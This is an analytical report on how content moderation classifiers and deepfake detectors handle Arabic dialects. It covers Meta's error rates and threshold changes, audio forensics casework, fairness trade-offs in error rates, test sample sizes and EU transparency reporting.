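The best-known figure, 77%, comes from Facebook's leaked documents and is probably the share of terrorism flags on Arabic posts that were wrong. Facebook disputed it. In Middle East Eye's *Facebook's Arabic language gaps leading to content suppression*, a spokesperson said the company had seen no evidence that its classifiers made errors "at anything like that rate". But the Associated Press had attributed the errors to human reviewers, so a denial about classifiers doesn't settle whether the figure is correct.

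Facebook also found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that went to appeal. The error rate for all its Arabic removals may be lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Suppose Facebook removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly. If 40% of the wrongly treated users appeal and 10% of the others do, each group files 80 appeals. Half of the appeals would then be justified, although only a fifth of the removals were wrong.

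Some of the known errors have little to do with dialect. In May 2021 Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa because its software had confused the mosque in Jerusalem with the Al Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, an armed group. The mosque has the same name in every variety of Arabic. Mai el-Mahdy, who worked on Arabic moderation at Facebook until 2017, said the company treated people who posted about militant activity as supporters unless they clearly condemned it. As with *shaheed*, a reviewer who understood every word would still have removed such posts. The most specific figure on dialect, reviewers' 90% error rate on Egyptian posts, comes from a single set of posts.

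Counts of removals also leave out what people stop writing. Hassan Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza, avoided the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner" and put symbols or spaces between the letters of militant groups' names. Facebook still took down his page, and in 2020 he had to start again for the 17th time.

Other users wrote in an old form of Arabic script without the dots that distinguish letters such as *b* and *t*. A fluent reader can usually work out the words from context, but a filter may never have encountered the undotted characters in training. Facebook's own documents show that this got past Instagram's hate speech filters, so it can help people spread hatred as well as avoid wrongful removals.

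### The lower thresholds of October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram and Meta made its filters stricter. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) drew on internal documents to report in the Wall Street Journal story *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* that the comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories. Meta then made the filters stricter again, only in the territories.

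US Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the story's figures in a letter to Meta that December. Meta generally hides a comment as hateful only if its system rates it 80% certain to break the rules. Meta cut this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories.

If the system's percentages are accurate, one in five comments that score exactly 80% is harmless, and so are three in four that score exactly 25%. The share of all hidden comments that are harmless would be lower, because many score well above the threshold. But Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell also reported that Meta's tools had struggled to parse Palestinian Arabic, so the percentages may have been least reliable where Meta set the lowest threshold.

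According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more of the Palestinian comments broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold to match the results in other regions.

That aim conflicts with treating harmless commenters equally. Suppose two areas have 10,000 comments each, of which 2% are harmful in one and 5% in the other, and the classifier has the error rates in the table above. The higher threshold leaves 100 of the first area's 200 harmful comments. The second area starts with 500, so it needs the lower threshold to get down to 100, which makes a harmless comment there six times as likely to be removed as one in the first area.

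Meta also assumes in its explanation that more of the comments were hateful. But a classifier that missed hateful comments in Palestinian Arabic would let more of them through even if Palestinians wrote no more of them than anyone else. In that case, lowering the threshold would be a poor substitute for a classifier that could detect hateful comments in the dialect.

The company set these thresholds by place rather than language. A Palestinian writing from Berlin would presumably have kept the normal threshold, while an English comment from Ramallah would have come under the strictest one. The change therefore shows unequal treatment of people in the Palestinian territories, but it doesn't show how much dialect contributed to the errors.

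Meta confirmed a similar change to its classifier for graphic violence. According to the Oversight Board's December 2023 decision *Al-Shifa Hospital*, Meta lowered the threshold for removing such content in posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, and had not restored the old threshold by December 11. Its software removed a video showing dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital. Meta then rejected the user's appeal automatically because a classifier had given the post a high confidence score for breaking the rules. Meta restored the video with a warning screen only after the Board selected the case.

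The mistake was about what the video showed, so better handling of Arabic would not have prevented it. But automated appeals are a particular risk for dialect speakers, because if one classifier removes a post after misclassifying a phrase, a second classifier with similar training will probably make the same error.

Two errors from October 2023 didn't depend on dialect either. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) reports that Meta acknowledged hiding some comments containing the Palestinian flag emoji in contexts it considered offensive. Instagram's translation tool translated profiles containing the word "Palestinian", the flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God" as "Palestinian terrorist", and Meta apologised.

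Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from more than 60 countries, a sample it said was not necessarily representative. The cases show that complaints about the suppression of pro-Palestinian posts were widespread. They can't give an error rate for Arabic, let alone for one dialect, because nobody knows how many similar posts stayed up.

### Harm that stayed up

There is less evidence that platforms miss harm in Arabic dialects, and most of it is several years old. One reason is that people usually notice when a platform removes their post, but nobody is told when a classifier misses a threat. Missed harm also takes more work to find. At the higher threshold in the first example, an auditor could find all 98 wrongly flagged posts by rereading the 198 flagged ones, but would have to read 9,802 unflagged posts to find the 100 harmful ones.

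The best-documented case is Iraq, where Facebook had almost no reviewers who knew the dialect in 2021. *Islamic extremists sidestep Facebook’s content police* (Scott, 2021) described Facebook groups that spent months that year sharing photos of beheadings and propaganda for Islamic State and the Taliban. Some posts championed violence in Iraq and Afghanistan, and at least one group had more than 100,000 members. But a moderator can recognise a photo of a beheading without knowing any Arabic, so a shortage of dialect speakers can't fully explain why these posts stayed up.

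Euronews (2022) reported in August on a network of Facebook pages selling guns in Iraq. That June, a student in Iraqi Kurdistan had killed two people with a gun he allegedly bought on Facebook. One seller's username was "I sell guns" in Kurdish. Kurdish is a separate language, not an Arabic dialect, so the username is evidence about a low-resource language.

According to a Meta manager, hateful comments from the Palestinian territories kept getting through in October 2023 after the first change to the company's filters. Many were probably in Palestinian Arabic, but without a count by dialect, we can't tell whether the filters missed a larger share of those than of comments in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

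Platforms can also miss harm because users have no practical way to report it, or because the platform doesn't search for it in their language. The Associated Press found that Afghans who tried to report hate speech on Facebook got menus only in English. When Facebook looked into the abuse of domestic workers in the Middle East, its engineers focused on English posts, and its list of suspicious words had none in Tagalog. Many of the workers come from the Philippines, where Tagalog is the main language, and better Arabic classifiers would not have found messages in Tagalog.

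Facebook told the Associated Press in 2021 that it had spent two years recruiting more staff who knew local dialects and topics, but conceded that on Arabic, "We still have more work to do". Meta later began routing Arabic posts by dialect, which should reduce both kinds of error, but outsiders can't check whether it has. Wrongful removal is the better-documented error for Arabic speakers on Meta's platforms, though not necessarily the more common one.

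### An alleged call in Iraqi Kurdistan

A suspected fake recording can stay up without a label even if no detector failed on its language. The Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* describes a two-minute clip that a party-affiliated news outlet posted on Facebook in October 2024, less than two weeks before the region's elections. In the clip, two men, supposedly leaders of a rival party, discuss rigging the vote. The outlet had about four million followers, and the post got about 200,000 views.

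Meta had several chances to examine the post:

1. A user reported it as misinformation on the day it appeared. Meta closed the report automatically.
2. A system that looks for posts likely to go viral selected it for review, but Meta closed that case too because the post wasn't spreading fast enough.
3. A second user reported it, and Meta closed the report. When this user appealed, Meta upheld its decision on the basis of a classifier's score.
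4. Meta then found three other posts with the same audio, which had more than 1.5 million views between them. It consulted a news organisation and an outside partner, and labelled those posts as possibly "digitally created or altered". It left the original post unlabelled.

Meta argued that labelling every copy automatically could mislabel posts that debunked or condemned the recording. The Board found this unconvincing. In June 2025, it ordered Meta to label the post and recommended labelling all copies of the manipulated recording.

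The evidence that the clip had been manipulated was fairly strong. Meta's outside sources cited stilted conversation, disjointed background sound and the ratings of AI detection tools. Tech4Peace, an Iraqi group, also told the Oversight Board that it had investigated the clip and found it fabricated.

This case provides little evidence about how detectors handle Kurdish or Arabic speech, because the clip had an English voiceover, with subtitles in English and Sorani Kurdish, and Meta told the Board that it could automatically identify AI-generated still images but not audio or video. For audio and video, Meta relied on users to disclose that they had used AI, which someone trying to deceive voters is unlikely to do.

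Language did matter after the detection stage, in two ways that even a perfect detector would not have fixed. Facebook was available in Sorani, but its warning labels were not. Meta also had no Kurdish-speaking fact-checkers available for the election.

### Recordings that analysts could not judge

WITNESS, a human rights organisation, launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to handle disputed recordings. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups send in suspicious material, and forensic experts analyse it for free. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* reports that four of the first six cases the Force investigated in depth were audio fakes.

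An early case shows the limits of even a confident verdict. In May 2023 the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, released a recording they said was of their leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, whom many Sudanese believed dead. According to the case file *Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo Audio Clip* (2023), the company DeepMedia split the clip into overlapping two-second fragments and ran its detector on them. The detector had been trained on genuine and synthetic speech in more than 15 languages, including Arabic, for which DeepMedia reported 98% accuracy. DeepMedia judged the recording authentic with 98% confidence.

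The company cautioned that it had not trained the detector on seven voice generators, including Bark and TortoiseTTS, and that the detector could not tell whether someone had spliced together fragments of old recordings. A second company, Medex Forensics, had found stretches of pure digital silence that suggested careful editing. The message could therefore have been faked using genuine recordings of Dagalo's voice.

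An unfamiliar generator could have affected the result more than the language did. DeepMedia reported missing 1.7% of Arabic fakes and wrongly flagging about 4% of genuine clips across all languages. If the clip had an even chance of being fake before the analysis, those rates would leave about a 2% chance that it was fake after a verdict of "authentic". If the detector missed half the fakes from an unfamiliar generator, that chance would be about one in three. The 98% figure also covers Arabic as a whole, and the case file has no separate result for Sudanese.

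In other cases the experts had trouble reaching a verdict at all. The table draws on anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, on anlen (2025), in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, and on Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*:

| Recording | Obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walkie-talkie talk in Sudan | Radio sound missing from the training data | Inconclusive |
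| Conversation in Sudan | A tool couldn't process the local language | Experts struggled to verify it |
| Alleged order by a former Cambodian prime minister | Some tools didn't support Khmer; noise and compression | Some tools couldn't analyse it |
| Libyan Arabic audio | Dialect missing from the training data | Less accurate results |
| Alleged voice of Georgia's president | Loud background music | Harder to analyse |
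| Alleged call by an Indian politician | Overlapping voices | Harder to analyse |

Detection failed for different reasons on the two recordings from the war in Sudan. More Sudanese speech in the training data might have helped with the conversation, though *TRIED* doesn't name its language, and Sudan has many besides Arabic. The added speech would have done little for the walkie-talkie recording, which needed a detector trained on radio sound.

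Libyan Arabic is the clearest sign of a dialect problem in the casework, because experts in 2025 named it as missing from their tools' training data. They also named Bolivian Spanish. Spanish has plenty of recorded speech, so tools may still do worse on some varieties of a well-resourced language. But these are the experts' explanations, and WITNESS didn't check them by testing the same tools on equally clear recordings in better-covered varieties.

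### Separating language from the recording

Most of the recordings had defects that would make detection harder in any language. Messaging apps and social networks compress files, which removes fine detail that a detector may rely on. People also record a clip as it plays on another device, which adds the sound of a second microphone and room and removes the original file's data. In a Bolivian case from 2025, the Force received a recording of an alleged WhatsApp conversation instead of the leaked audio.

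Short clips are also a problem. A four-second voice message contains only two separate two-second fragments, compared with 30 in a one-minute speech, so one cough or burst of noise can decide the result. Overlapping the fragments produces more scores but little new information.

Wojciak and anlen report that audio detectors appear to be moving towards models that work equally well in every language. If so, dialect will affect the tools' results less, but knowing the dialect will still help people check those results. Several times in 2025, experts who didn't know the local language had to rely on the tools' results alone and couldn't spot possible errors. In another case, a native Spanish linguist helped confirm that an alleged recording of Evo Morales, Bolivia's former president, was authentic by examining its rhythm and grammar. An Arabic case might need the same help from someone who knows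 the speaker's dialect.

Comparing a disputed voice with verified recordings of the supposed speaker can also help. Wojciak and anlen consider this essential for leaked conversations, and cite alleged recordings of the Iraqi politician Nofal Abu Raghif as an example. It works best for people with many public recordings. A president may have hours of speeches online, though perhaps mostly in formal Arabic, while a local activist may have none.

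An "inconclusive" verdict is better than a false one, but it still leaves fakes unrefuted and real recordings open to denial. When a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate dismissed a genuine video of a speech as a deepfake, the Force's experts confirmed that it was real but found this hard to prove.

*TRIED* turns the lessons of this casework into a checklist for developers of detection tools, worth up to 177 points. An item earns three points for "yes", two for planned work with a reason, and one for "no" with a reason. A developer who answered "no" to every item, with reasons, would therefore get a third of the points. Developers score their own tools, and the total measures how they built and maintain a tool, not how often it is wrong.

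The checklist is more specific about recordings than about language. It has separate items for whether a tool was trained on compressed files, noisy audio, telephone-like sound and radio conversations. The three items that mention language cover the tool's stated limits, multilingual support for users and periodic reviews. None covers whether the training data included the languages or dialects that people will submit, so a tool could score well without having trained on any Libyan speech, even though the accompanying criteria call for attention to underrepresented languages.

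## What equal safety coverage would require

A company that promised to protect speakers of every dialect equally could mean at least three things: the same error rates for each dialect, a minimum standard for each, or effort on each in proportion to the risk its speakers face. These promises can lead to different decisions about the same classifier.

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful messages in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), 10% in Egyptian and 20% in Yemeni. A company could make the rates equal by weakening the classifier until it missed 20% in all three, without protecting anyone better. A minimum standard, such as missing no more than 10% in any dialect, would rule that out. It would require improvement in Yemeni but still allow the miss rate in Egyptian to be twice that in MSA.

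Matching effort to risk requires knowing how much harm each error causes. Say users write 10,000 harmful messages a week in Egyptian Arabic and 1,000 in Yemeni Arabic, and the company can afford to halve the miss rate in only one dialect. It would catch 500 more messages by choosing Egyptian and 100 more by choosing Yemeni. But if a missed threat is ten times as likely to end in violence in Yemen as in Egypt, choosing Yemeni would prevent more violence. Facebook defended its ranking of countries on similar grounds, but outsiders couldn't check how it had judged the risks.

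A minimum standard for every dialect, with extra effort where the danger is greater, seems the most practical of these goals. Outsiders can check whether a company meets the standard, and the company can't meet it by making another group worse off. Someone still has to choose the numbers, and a standard for missed harm needs a matching limit on wrongful flags, or a company could meet it by flagging nearly everything.

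### Why equal error rates don't make flags equally reliable

Even a company that achieved equal error rates would not treat dialects equally in every sense. Take two dialects in which a classifier catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

| | 2% of messages harmful | 10% of messages harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 180 of 200 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 490 of 9,800 | 450 of 9,000 |
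| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 67% |

If the platform removed every flagged message, it would wrongly remove nearly three messages for each one it correctly removed in the dialect with few harmful messages, and one for every two it correctly removed in the other dialect.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ. With *P* for precision, *r* for the base rate and *m* for the miss rate, the false positive rate *f* has to be:

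f = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − P) / P] × (1 − m)

If two dialects have the same precision and miss rate but different shares of harmful messages, their false positive rates must differ. The platform would have to cut the false positive rate in the first dialect from 5% to 0.9% to make 67% of flags correct there while still catching 90% of the harm. A harmless message in the other dialect would then be more than five times as likely to be flagged.

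Chouldechova wrote about scores that predict whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. Critics of one such score found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The company behind the score replied that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were true because the groups reoffended at different rates in the data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

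*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves, whatever the threshold. It set three conditions. Scores should be accurate as probabilities in each group, so that, for example, 80% of the messages scored 0.8 are harmful. The average score of harmful messages should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of harmless messages.

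A little algebra shows why these conditions conflict. Call the average score of harmful messages *x* and that of harmless ones *y*. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the average over all the messages in a dialect equals its base rate:

rx + (1 − r)y = r

This rearranges to:

y / (1 − x) = r / (1 − r)

The left side is the same for both dialects, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect classifier, for which *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the left side is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can be approximately met only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

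The proofs show that a difference in base rates can force a company to choose between kinds of equality, but that difference doesn't explain or excuse higher rates of both false positives and false negatives in one dialect. The tuned Jais model had higher rates of both on Moroccan prompts than on Syrian ones. The measured base rate may also be wrong, since reviewers who misread a dialect can make harm look more common in it than it is.

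### How many examples a test needs

A company or regulator that wants to enforce any of these standards has to measure errors separately for each dialect. The number of test items needed to estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Measuring a miss rate of about 5% to within two percentage points would take about 460 harmful items per dialect. Doing this for each of seven kinds of harm in six varieties of Arabic would take about 19,000.

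The ArabicDialectSafety test set has 193 Algerian prompts, 153 of them harmful. That gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points for Algerian as a whole, but only about 18 of the prompts are hate speech. A classifier that caught all 18 could still be missing 15% of Algerian hate speech. Including the training data, Zaghouani and colleagues collected 19,219 harmful prompts, almost exactly the number a full test would need. But about half of them are in MSA, and prompts used to train a classifier can't also be used to test it.

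Measuring how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless content requires a separate sample of harmless items. Estimating a false positive rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 such items per dialect, on varied subjects. The test set has only about 40 harmless Algerian prompts.

Real messages would make a better test than prompts written for the test, but most of them are harmless. If 1% of messages in a dialect are harmful, auditors would have to read about 46,000 random messages to find 460 harmful ones. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 380 hours, which a large platform could easily pay for in each dialect. To find 460 examples of a harm that appears in one message in 10,000, they would have to read 4.6 million messages.

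Auditors can save time by reading more of the messages that the classifier scored as suspicious and weighting the results accordingly, but this helps little in estimating the miss rate because many missed messages have low scores. Suppose a platform leaves 980,000 messages unflagged, and auditors read 1,000 of them and find two harmful ones. Their best estimate is 1,960 missed messages, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 240 to 7,100.

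### What EU law requires companies to publish

In the European Union, companies already publish some error rates by language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out how platforms must report under the Digital Services Act. The largest platforms must give the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Like the staffing figures, these figures leave out Arabic, and a German dialect would presumably count as German.

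The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked those of eight platforms and found that only four had reported by language. The last column below is calculated from the other figures:

| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
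|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| X | 7 languages | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | By country | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | By country | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| YouTube, user posts | By country | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
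| Pinterest | None | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 75% |

Accuracy, precision and miss rate together determine what share of the tested items broke the rules. With *A* for accuracy:

r = (1 − A) / [m + (1 − m)(1 − P) / P]

The results are rough because a company's overall figures may combine several systems, but they suggest that Facebook and YouTube calculated their figures on material that was about 99% harmless, while TikTok used material that almost all broke the rules. Precision depends heavily on the share of material that breaks the rules, so these figures can't show which platform is more accurate. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items, because a system with its precision and recall would be at least 88% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy Snapchat reported.

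Some of the confusion comes from the regulation, which requires companies to report recall "for automatically removed content". To calculate recall, a company must also look for violations among the posts it left up. YouTube's recall of 0.15% probably reflects an unusual way of counting, since a system that missed nearly all violations would be of little use.

Facebook's systems missed nearly half of the violating content, but their accuracy still rounds to 100% because so little content violates the rules. A system could therefore meet a regulator's requirement of 99% accuracy in every dialect and still miss much of the violating content.

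The regulation also encourages companies to describe, where possible, how error rates vary between groups such as "demographic categories". A company could use that field to report on Moroccan or Iraqi Arabic, but it doesn't have to. To do so, it would need to know which language its users write in, and Snapchat said it generally doesn't track this. Trujillo and colleagues report that Snapchat used countries instead, which would count a Moroccan user in Brussels under Belgium.

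Outside the EU, the public figures are even less specific. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a global precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. If Iraqi Arabic made up 1% of Facebook's enforcement decisions and half of those were wrong, raising precision for Iraqi Arabic to 91% would improve the global figure by only 0.4 points.

Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't replace error rates. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Total appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta was evidently making more mistakes, but the number of mistakes couldn't be determined from appeals.

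Outsiders also need a way to check the figures that companies do publish. For this reason, Zornetta (2026) considers the independent audits required by Article 37 one of the Digital Services Act's most significant innovations. For an audit to be useful to dialect speakers, the auditors would need native speakers to label a random sample that includes posts the platform left up.

### Thresholds set by dialect

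If a classifier gives higher scores to all messages in one dialect, a company can set a separate threshold for that dialect. Suppose a shared threshold wrongly flags 4% of harmless Syrian messages and 16% of harmless Moroccan ones, and a higher threshold would cut the Moroccan rate to 4%. The company would need several hundred correctly labelled Moroccan messages to find that threshold, and would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the classifier. The higher threshold would also let through more harmful Moroccan messages.

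The company must also recognise Moroccan when it sees it. If its software identifies 80% of Moroccan messages correctly and applies the ordinary threshold to the rest, the false positive rate would be:

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 16% = 6.4%

Most of the benefit remains. With software that identified the dialect correctly 56% of the time, like the best entry on new recordings in NADI 2026's dialect test, the rate would be 9.3%. The software would also mistake some Syrian messages for Moroccan ones, so the platform would apply the lenient threshold to them and miss more harmful messages. People could exploit this by adding a few Moroccan words to a threat.

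Separate thresholds can also make treatment less equal, as Meta's stricter setting for the Palestinian territories did. Publishing the thresholds and the error rates behind them would help outsiders tell whether a separate threshold is a correction or discrimination, although exact thresholds might help people evade the filter. When the Oversight Board asked how Meta set thresholds, Meta replied that it had already explained this publicly. It listed severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation as the factors that decide what reviewers see first, but gave no thresholds.

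### Native reviewers and paid contributors

Native speakers can correct many wrongful flags, but a platform may need a lot of reviewers. If a dialect's speakers write a million messages a day, of which 2% are harmful, the classifier in the first table would flag 67,000. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they reviewed 700 to 1,000 items a day, so checking every flag would take about 70 to 95 people working each day. They would not see the 2,000 harmful messages a day that the classifier missed.

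Their decisions also can't be used to measure the classifier's error rate. Meta says it intentionally sends reviewers content on which its classifiers perform poorly, because those decisions improve the next version most. This makes the classifier look worse than it is on ordinary posts, so a company needs a separate random sample of posts to estimate error rates.

Hiring rules would have to specify the dialect. Under the EU regulation, moderators have enough expertise in a language if they reach level B2, which is upper-intermediate on the European scale for language learners. A similar rule for Arabic might test only MSA, and a reviewer could speak MSA well without understanding a Libyan insult.

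Suitable reviewers are also scarce in some languages. Abdullahi and colleagues had one volunteer check 20 translations in each of four African languages. They used those judgements to choose a minimum quality score, then applied it to languages for which they had no native speaker. They acknowledge that the same score may not mean the same quality in every language.

Paying people to write or record new examples avoids taking private messages without permission. Zaghouani and colleagues obtained informed consent, set pay with regional wages in mind and let contributors skip upsetting prompts or withdraw. They also limit the data to approved academic researchers for non-commercial use, which makes misuse harder but prevents a small local platform from training its filter on the prompts. Inventing the prompts protected real users' privacy, but the prompts lack the spontaneous language that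 a classifier has to handle in use.

Voice recordings need broader consent. A recording that helps train a detector could also help someone train a voice generator or clone the speaker, so contributors should know who will receive it. Letting them withdraw later only partly protects them, because deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

### "Undecided" verdicts and records of origin

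A detector that can answer "undecided" uses two thresholds. For example, it could call a recording genuine if its score is below 0.2 and fake if it is above 0.8, and send everything in between to an expert. This should reduce false accusations in dialects the detector handles badly, if its scores are less extreme there. They may not be, because a detector can give extreme but wrong scores to speech unlike its training data.

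A company could hide a gap in coverage by letting its detector leave clips undecided. Suppose the detector gives a verdict on 95% of clips in Modern Standard Arabic but only 60% of clips in Libyan Arabic, and 3% of its verdicts are wrong in each. Its published error rates would be equal, although Libyan clips would be eight times as likely to be left undecided. The company should therefore publish the share of undecided clips alongside the error rates. It also has to choose what users see while a clip is undecided, since a label such as "unverified" would cast doubt on many genuine Libyan recordings.

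Records of a file's origin don't depend on dialect, so they would help with the Libyan recording as much as with an English one. A phone or editing program can attach a cryptographically signed record of when and how it made a file, and if someone later changes the file, it will no longer match the signature.

But such a record helps only if the file still carries it. Messaging apps may remove it, and playing a clip aloud and recording it on a second phone creates a new file with a new history, as in the Bolivian case that WITNESS handled. If platforms treated unsigned files as suspicious, people with older phones would suffer most. A record that names the device or its owner could also endanger someone who films soldiers or police, so people need a way to prove that a recording is authentic without revealing who made it.

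### Who should build and control the tools

Platforms can best measure errors because they have the messages, the scores and the thresholds. They also have reasons to keep the results private. SMEX reports that civil society groups have asked Meta for years to disclose its list of dangerous organisations and individuals and the terms it bans outright. Meta has refused, and it also declined to publish regular totals for the list, saying people could misinterpret them without the full list and process.

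Regional institutes have built much of the Arabic data. Zaghouani's team is based at two universities in Qatar and received funding from the country's national research fund. Researchers there can recruit dialect speakers and publish results that embarrass a platform, but they can't see which posts the platform removed or how it scored them. Working in a region also doesn't guarantee coverage of its dialects, since the team's collection has no Gulf Arabic.

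Governments can pay for tools that no company would find profitable. In September 2026 the Dubai Electronic Security Center launched Sarab, a detector of fake videos. According to Al Bayan's *«سراب» يكشف التزييف العميق بدقة تصل إلى 91 %* (2026), it is the first open-source deepfake detector from a government body in the Arab region. It can analyse videos as short as seven seconds, while the other open-source models the centre tested needed at least 15.

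The centre reports an accuracy of up to 91%, and 89% on data that the model had not seen in training. If Sarab missed 11% of fakes and wrongly flagged 11% of real videos, and one video in 100 were fake, about 8% of the videos it flagged would be fake. The accuracy figures are overall, so they don't show how well it does on different dialects. The centre plans to release the model publicly, which would let researchers in other countries test it on their own videos. Public release matters because a government that controlled the only trusted detector could dismiss real footage of its abuses as fake.

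Abdullahi and colleagues want local regions to have "a measure of sovereignty" over what counts as acceptable. A filter that takes written rules makes this possible, because a community can change the rules without training a new model. Control was more mixed in their own project, where the questions came from African experts, but Google led the effort that collected them and GPT-5 turned them into rules.

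Local control also raises the question of who speaks for a community. Religious leaders and human rights advocates both contributed questions, and they might disagree about whether to allow a post on leaving a religion. Even when everything was in English, the models made the most errors on politics and government (6.5%) and on culture and religion (6.3%). Filters need local knowledge most on these subjects, and local authorities have the strongest motive to silence people on them.

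No single group has both the access and the independence to do the whole job. Platforms could supply random samples and run the systems, regional institutes could recruit and pay native speakers to label the samples, and independent auditors could publish the error rates. Users and local groups could help write the rules, with minority protections that neither a government nor a local majority could remove.

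### Better detection and censorship

The most serious objection to equal coverage is that it may make censorship easier. A model that can detect threats in Iraqi Arabic can also detect jokes about a minister. If a filter applies whatever policy its owner writes, a government could make it flag criticism instead of threats by writing one new paragraph. Some people avoid filters by writing Arabic without dots or putting symbols inside words, and a better model would stop these methods from working for dissidents as well as for armed groups.

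Software that identifies dialects can help send a post to the right reviewer, but it creates a separate privacy risk because the dialect label may indicate where an anonymous writer grew up. A platform could reduce this risk by deleting the label after the review and never attaching it to an account. Auditors would still need dialect labels for the sample they check, but not the writers' names.

Poor detection would not reliably protect dissidents, because a platform can censor people with a crude filter. The Oversight Board said that Meta's old rule on *shaheed* led to "the censoring of millions of people", and applying that rule took little more than recognising a word. A government that doesn't mind removing harmless posts can do the same. Better detection matters more to a government that wants to find particular critics without disrupting everyone else. But poor detection also leaves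 those critics exposed to threats.

The balance therefore depends partly on who can order removals and whether the public finds out. Meta's update for the second half of 2025 describes reports on removal requests from EU governments, including requests based on Meta's own rules, and a separate report on requests from Turkish courts and authorities. For other countries, Meta points to its figures on posts restricted under local law and to selected case studies. But when a government reports a post, Meta first checks the post against its own rules and, if the post breaks them, removes it everywhere. So an Egyptian user can't learn from the local-law figures how many posts Meta removed under its own rules after the Egyptian government reported them.
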